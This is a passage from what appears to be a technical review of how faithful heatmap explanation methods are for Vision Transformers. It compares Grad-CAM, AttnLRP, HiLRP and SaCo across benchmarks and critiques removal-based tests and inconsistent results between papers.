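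Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, count stability as part of faithfulness. They found that slight changes to an image can move a Vision Transformer's attention to the wrong region. Their definition requires both the most-attended patches and the predicted probabilities to stay nearly the same under such changes. The second condition matters because a faithful map should change if the model starts relying on different evidence. To reduce this instability, they add noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model before classification, so the map explains this combined system rather than the original classifier.

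### Rankings that do not carry over

A method that works well on one network may work poorly on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of networks. The mean correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17.

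Some of this disagreement may be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 in the Pointing Game, so a few images could change their order. But some reversals are too large to be noise. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but 0.49 on ViT-B/16, and Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2. A ranking from convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence about a Transformer, and results for ViT-Base are weak evidence about newer designs.

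### Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT

Grad-CAM scored 0.70 in the Pointing Game on EfficientViT-B1 and 0.55 on the larger EfficientViT-B2. Its energy-based score on B2 was 0.27, not far above the 0.18 for a uniform map. Nishankar's team gives incompatible explanations in its two papers.

In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues write that Grad-CAM responds almost uniformly on EfficientViT because linear attention leaves no spatial feature map at the end of the network. In the benchmark, however, they report finding a 7 by 7 feature map, the same size as in Swin and PVT, and attribute the failure to the map's flatness. Across 20 images, feature strength varied less between cells in EfficientViT than in Swin, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.29 against 0.56.

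The benchmark is more convincing about whether the map exists, because it includes a direct check of the dimensions. Both papers also report Grad-CAM scores for EfficientViT, which would be impossible without a spatial layer. The benchmark's results also contradict the claim of a nearly uniform heatmap. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.46 on Swin on a measure of how concentrated a map is, so the EfficientViT heatmap has a clear peak, although it is often in the wrong place.

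The cause of the misplaced peak is less certain. The benchmark paper attributes the flat features to linear attention, which lets every location draw on the whole image. But ViT-B/16 also has global attention, and Grad-CAM works well there. Flat features could still produce a good map if their weights separated the object from the background. Averaging the gradients could also be the cause if the layers above the feature map treat positions differently. Running HiResCAM on the same layer would test this, but neither paper includes this test.

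### HiLRP and Shapley values

On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP scored 0.97 and Grad-CAM scored 0.55. Nishankar and colleagues' abstract gives 0.55 as the score "for competing methods", but SmoothGrad and VarGrad each scored 0.92, and the naive extension of AttnLRP scored 0.93 even though its relevance added up to zero. HiLRP therefore led the best competitor by 0.04, which is within the margin of error for 100 images.

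HiLRP scored 0.70 on ViT-Base, below AttnLRP (0.78) and Grad-CAM (0.93), but its average over the paper's eight Transformers was the highest, at about 0.91. The researchers also claim that its scores varied least between networks, but in their table they ranged from 0.70 to 0.98, a wider range than AttnLRP's 0.78 to 0.98.

They warn that the Pointing Game is too easy on these images, because most objects are large and near the centre. A fixed blob at the centre that does not depend on the image also scores very high, and it beat every real method on two other localization measures.

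They compared the maps with Shapley values for segments of the image, a test that does not depend on where the object is. AttnLRP's even split also comes from Shapley values, which are averages. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0 with nothing visible, 6 with only the head, 4 with only the body, and 7 with both. The head adds 6 if it is revealed first and 3 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.5. The body adds 4 or 1, so its Shapley value is 2.5.

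Many segments have too many possible orders to try them all, so the researchers sampled 64 orders for each of 50 images. The table shows the rank correlations between the estimated Shapley values and the maps.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |

The margin of error is about 0.06 for each value, so HiLRP and Grad-CAM are not clearly different on Swin or PVT. On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM's agreement with the Shapley values is close to zero. This suggests that Grad-CAM scored poorly on the Pointing Game because its map was wrong about the classifier, not because the classifier relied on the background. The Shapley comparison doesn't cover ViT-Base or AttnLRP, and HiLRP's own developers ran it.

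### Two scores for AttnLRP

AttnLRP has a Pointing Game score of 0.83 on ViT-Base in the benchmark, but Buratti and colleagues report a score of 0.484 in the GradSkip paper, which is lower than the benchmark's score for a random point. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

| | Benchmark | GradSkip paper |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 from ImageNet-S (stated) | 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set |
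| Model | Public ViT-B/16 from the timm library | ViT-Base, exact checkpoint not given |
| AttnLRP rules | Taylor rule for softmax, even split at products | Not given |
| Negative relevance | Absolute value taken | Not given |
| Smoothing | None described | None described |

The choice of images is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference. RISE scored similarly in both papers (0.73 and 0.753), so the two sets of images seem about equally hard. A single bad checkpoint is not a sufficient explanation either, because AttnLRP's scores on DeiT-Base also differ, with 0.472 in the GradSkip paper and 0.84 in the HiLRP paper.

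However, differences in how the images were prepared could matter. The benchmark normalized all images with the standard ImageNet statistics, whereas Nishankar and colleagues used each model's own in the HiLRP paper. They warn that the wrong statistics can severely reduce a model's accuracy and invalidate its heatmaps. Normalization also determines which colour has a value of zero and therefore gets no relevance from gradient times input.

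Using absolute instead of signed relevance could raise or lower the score. If the strongest positive pixel is on the dog with a relevance of 5, and a background pixel has −6, the signed map scores a hit and the absolute map a miss. If the strongest positive pixel is on the background and a negative value of greater magnitude is on the dog, the results are reversed.

Smoothing could make an even larger difference in the Pointing Game, which scores only the most relevant pixel. Suppose every pixel in a 16 by 16 patch on the dog has a relevance of 2, and one background pixel has 5 while the rest of its patch has 0. The raw map misses because its highest value is in the background. Averaging over patches gives 2 on the dog and about 0.02 in the background patch, so the smoothed map scores a hit.

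AttnLRP's pixel maps appear to be sensitive to small changes in the image. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) show an example in which AttnLRP highlights different features after a 5-degree rotation and small shifts. They attribute such instability partly to grid patterns from the patch embedding. Their method holds attention weights and divisors constant, then averages over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. The example doesn't show how often AttnLRP's peak misses the object, but it makes smoothing a plausible factor.

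The GradSkip paper also tested two other LRP methods. On ViT-Base, these and AttnLRP had the three lowest Pointing Game scores of all 11 methods. The cause could be a shared processing step or a real weakness of LRP on that checkpoint, but the missing details make it impossible to tell which.

The score of 0.484 is therefore weak evidence that AttnLRP points no better than chance, and GradSkip's large lead over AttnLRP may not hold in other setups. The benchmark's 0.83 does not prove that the lower score is a mistake. In both papers, a CAM method points at objects more reliably than AttnLRP on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 in the benchmark, and Finer-CAM scored 0.805 in the GradSkip paper.

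### What removing pixels measures

Insertion–deletion and similar tests do not rely on the assumption that the classifier uses the labelled object. But these tests use damaged images that are unlike the training data, so the classifier's output may change because of the damage itself, as with Score-CAM's masks.

The fill colour can change which method scores better. Buratti and colleagues compared Finer-CAM with ViT-CX, a method that measures the effect of masks, on ViT-Base with ImageNet. Finer-CAM had the better insertion–deletion score when the fill was the mean colour (0.37 against 0.28) or black (0.37 against 0.31), but ViT-CX scored better with random values (0.35 against 0.31).

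*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026), a paper on a model that estimates a person's pulse from video, claims that replacing pixels with the mean colour keeps the input within the training distribution. This is doubtful because flat patches of that colour in the middle of a face are uncommon in the training data, even though the colour itself may be common.

Removal can also underestimate a region's importance when another region provides the same evidence. In the dog example, hiding the head lowers the score from 7 to 4, and hiding the body lowers it from 7 to 6. These drops total 4, but hiding both parts lowers the score by 7. If either part alone were enough for the full score, hiding just one would have no effect.

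Faithfulness Correlation, a common removal test, replaces small sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the output with the relevance of the replaced pixels. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues argue that this test cannot distinguish good maps from bad ones on modern Vision Transformers because these models are so robust to missing regions. In the benchmark, each method's average score on each network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods.

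The test's settings may explain this result better than the robustness of Transformers. Each set contained 224 pixels, about 0.4% of the image, and the benchmark used 20 sets per image. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across images, about what chance would produce. The average correlations were also close to zero on ResNet-50, which is not a Transformer. Discarding the signs of the relevance values can weaken the correlation further.

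Transformers do react strongly enough to larger removals for a test to distinguish between methods. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), which proposes a method called BiCAM, set the 196 patches to zero one by one, starting with either the most or the least important. On ImageNet, the difference between the areas under the curves for the two orders was 0.27 for attention rollout, 0.34 for LRP, 0.37 for Attention-Guided CAM and 0.38 for BiCAM (higher is better). However, the images with the most patches removed are also the least like ordinary photographs.

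### Removing one group at a time

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, criticize the usual tests because they remove pixels cumulatively. When such a test reaches the least important tenth of the pixels, it has already removed the other nine tenths, so it never directly compares the effects of different tenths. These tests also use only the pixels' importance ranking, so a map that rates one region slightly above another gets the same score as a map that rates it a hundred times higher.

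Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), divides the pixels into equal groups by relevance and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. For each pair of groups, it checks whether the one with more relevance also causes the larger drop in confidence. With $s_i$ for the total relevance of group $i$, and groups numbered from most to least relevant,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)},$$

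where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the drops are in the expected order and −1 if they are not. The result lies between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose three groups have relevances of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly ranked above the other two, so its differences in relevance from them, 3 and 5, are added. The last two are in the wrong order, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. The coefficient is $(3+5-2)/(3+5+2) = 0.6$.

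Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three Vision Transformers and three sets of images. SaCo's rank correlations with four existing removal measures were only 0.18 to 0.22, while those measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. The researchers report that SaCo separated some advanced methods from random maps where the existing measures failed to. They also found that using gradients and combining several layers made attention-based maps more faithful.

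The low correlations show that SaCo measures something different, but not that it measures faithfulness better. It still relies on damaged images, and removing one group at a time makes it more vulnerable to duplicate evidence. If a dog's head and body fall into different groups and either is enough for recognition, removing only one has little effect, so SaCo may penalize a map that correctly highlights both. A cumulative test would eventually remove both. SaCo also depends on the assumption that relevance should predict the effect of removal, but relevance that adds up to the model's score often cannot predict it, as the multiplication example in the section on conservation showed.

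*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) later used four faithfulness measures to test classifiers that produce their own heatmaps. Random maps came last on every measure in every test. This shows that common removal tests can sometimes detect a map with no information in it, but it doesn't refute the finding of Wu's team, because the models and explanations were different.
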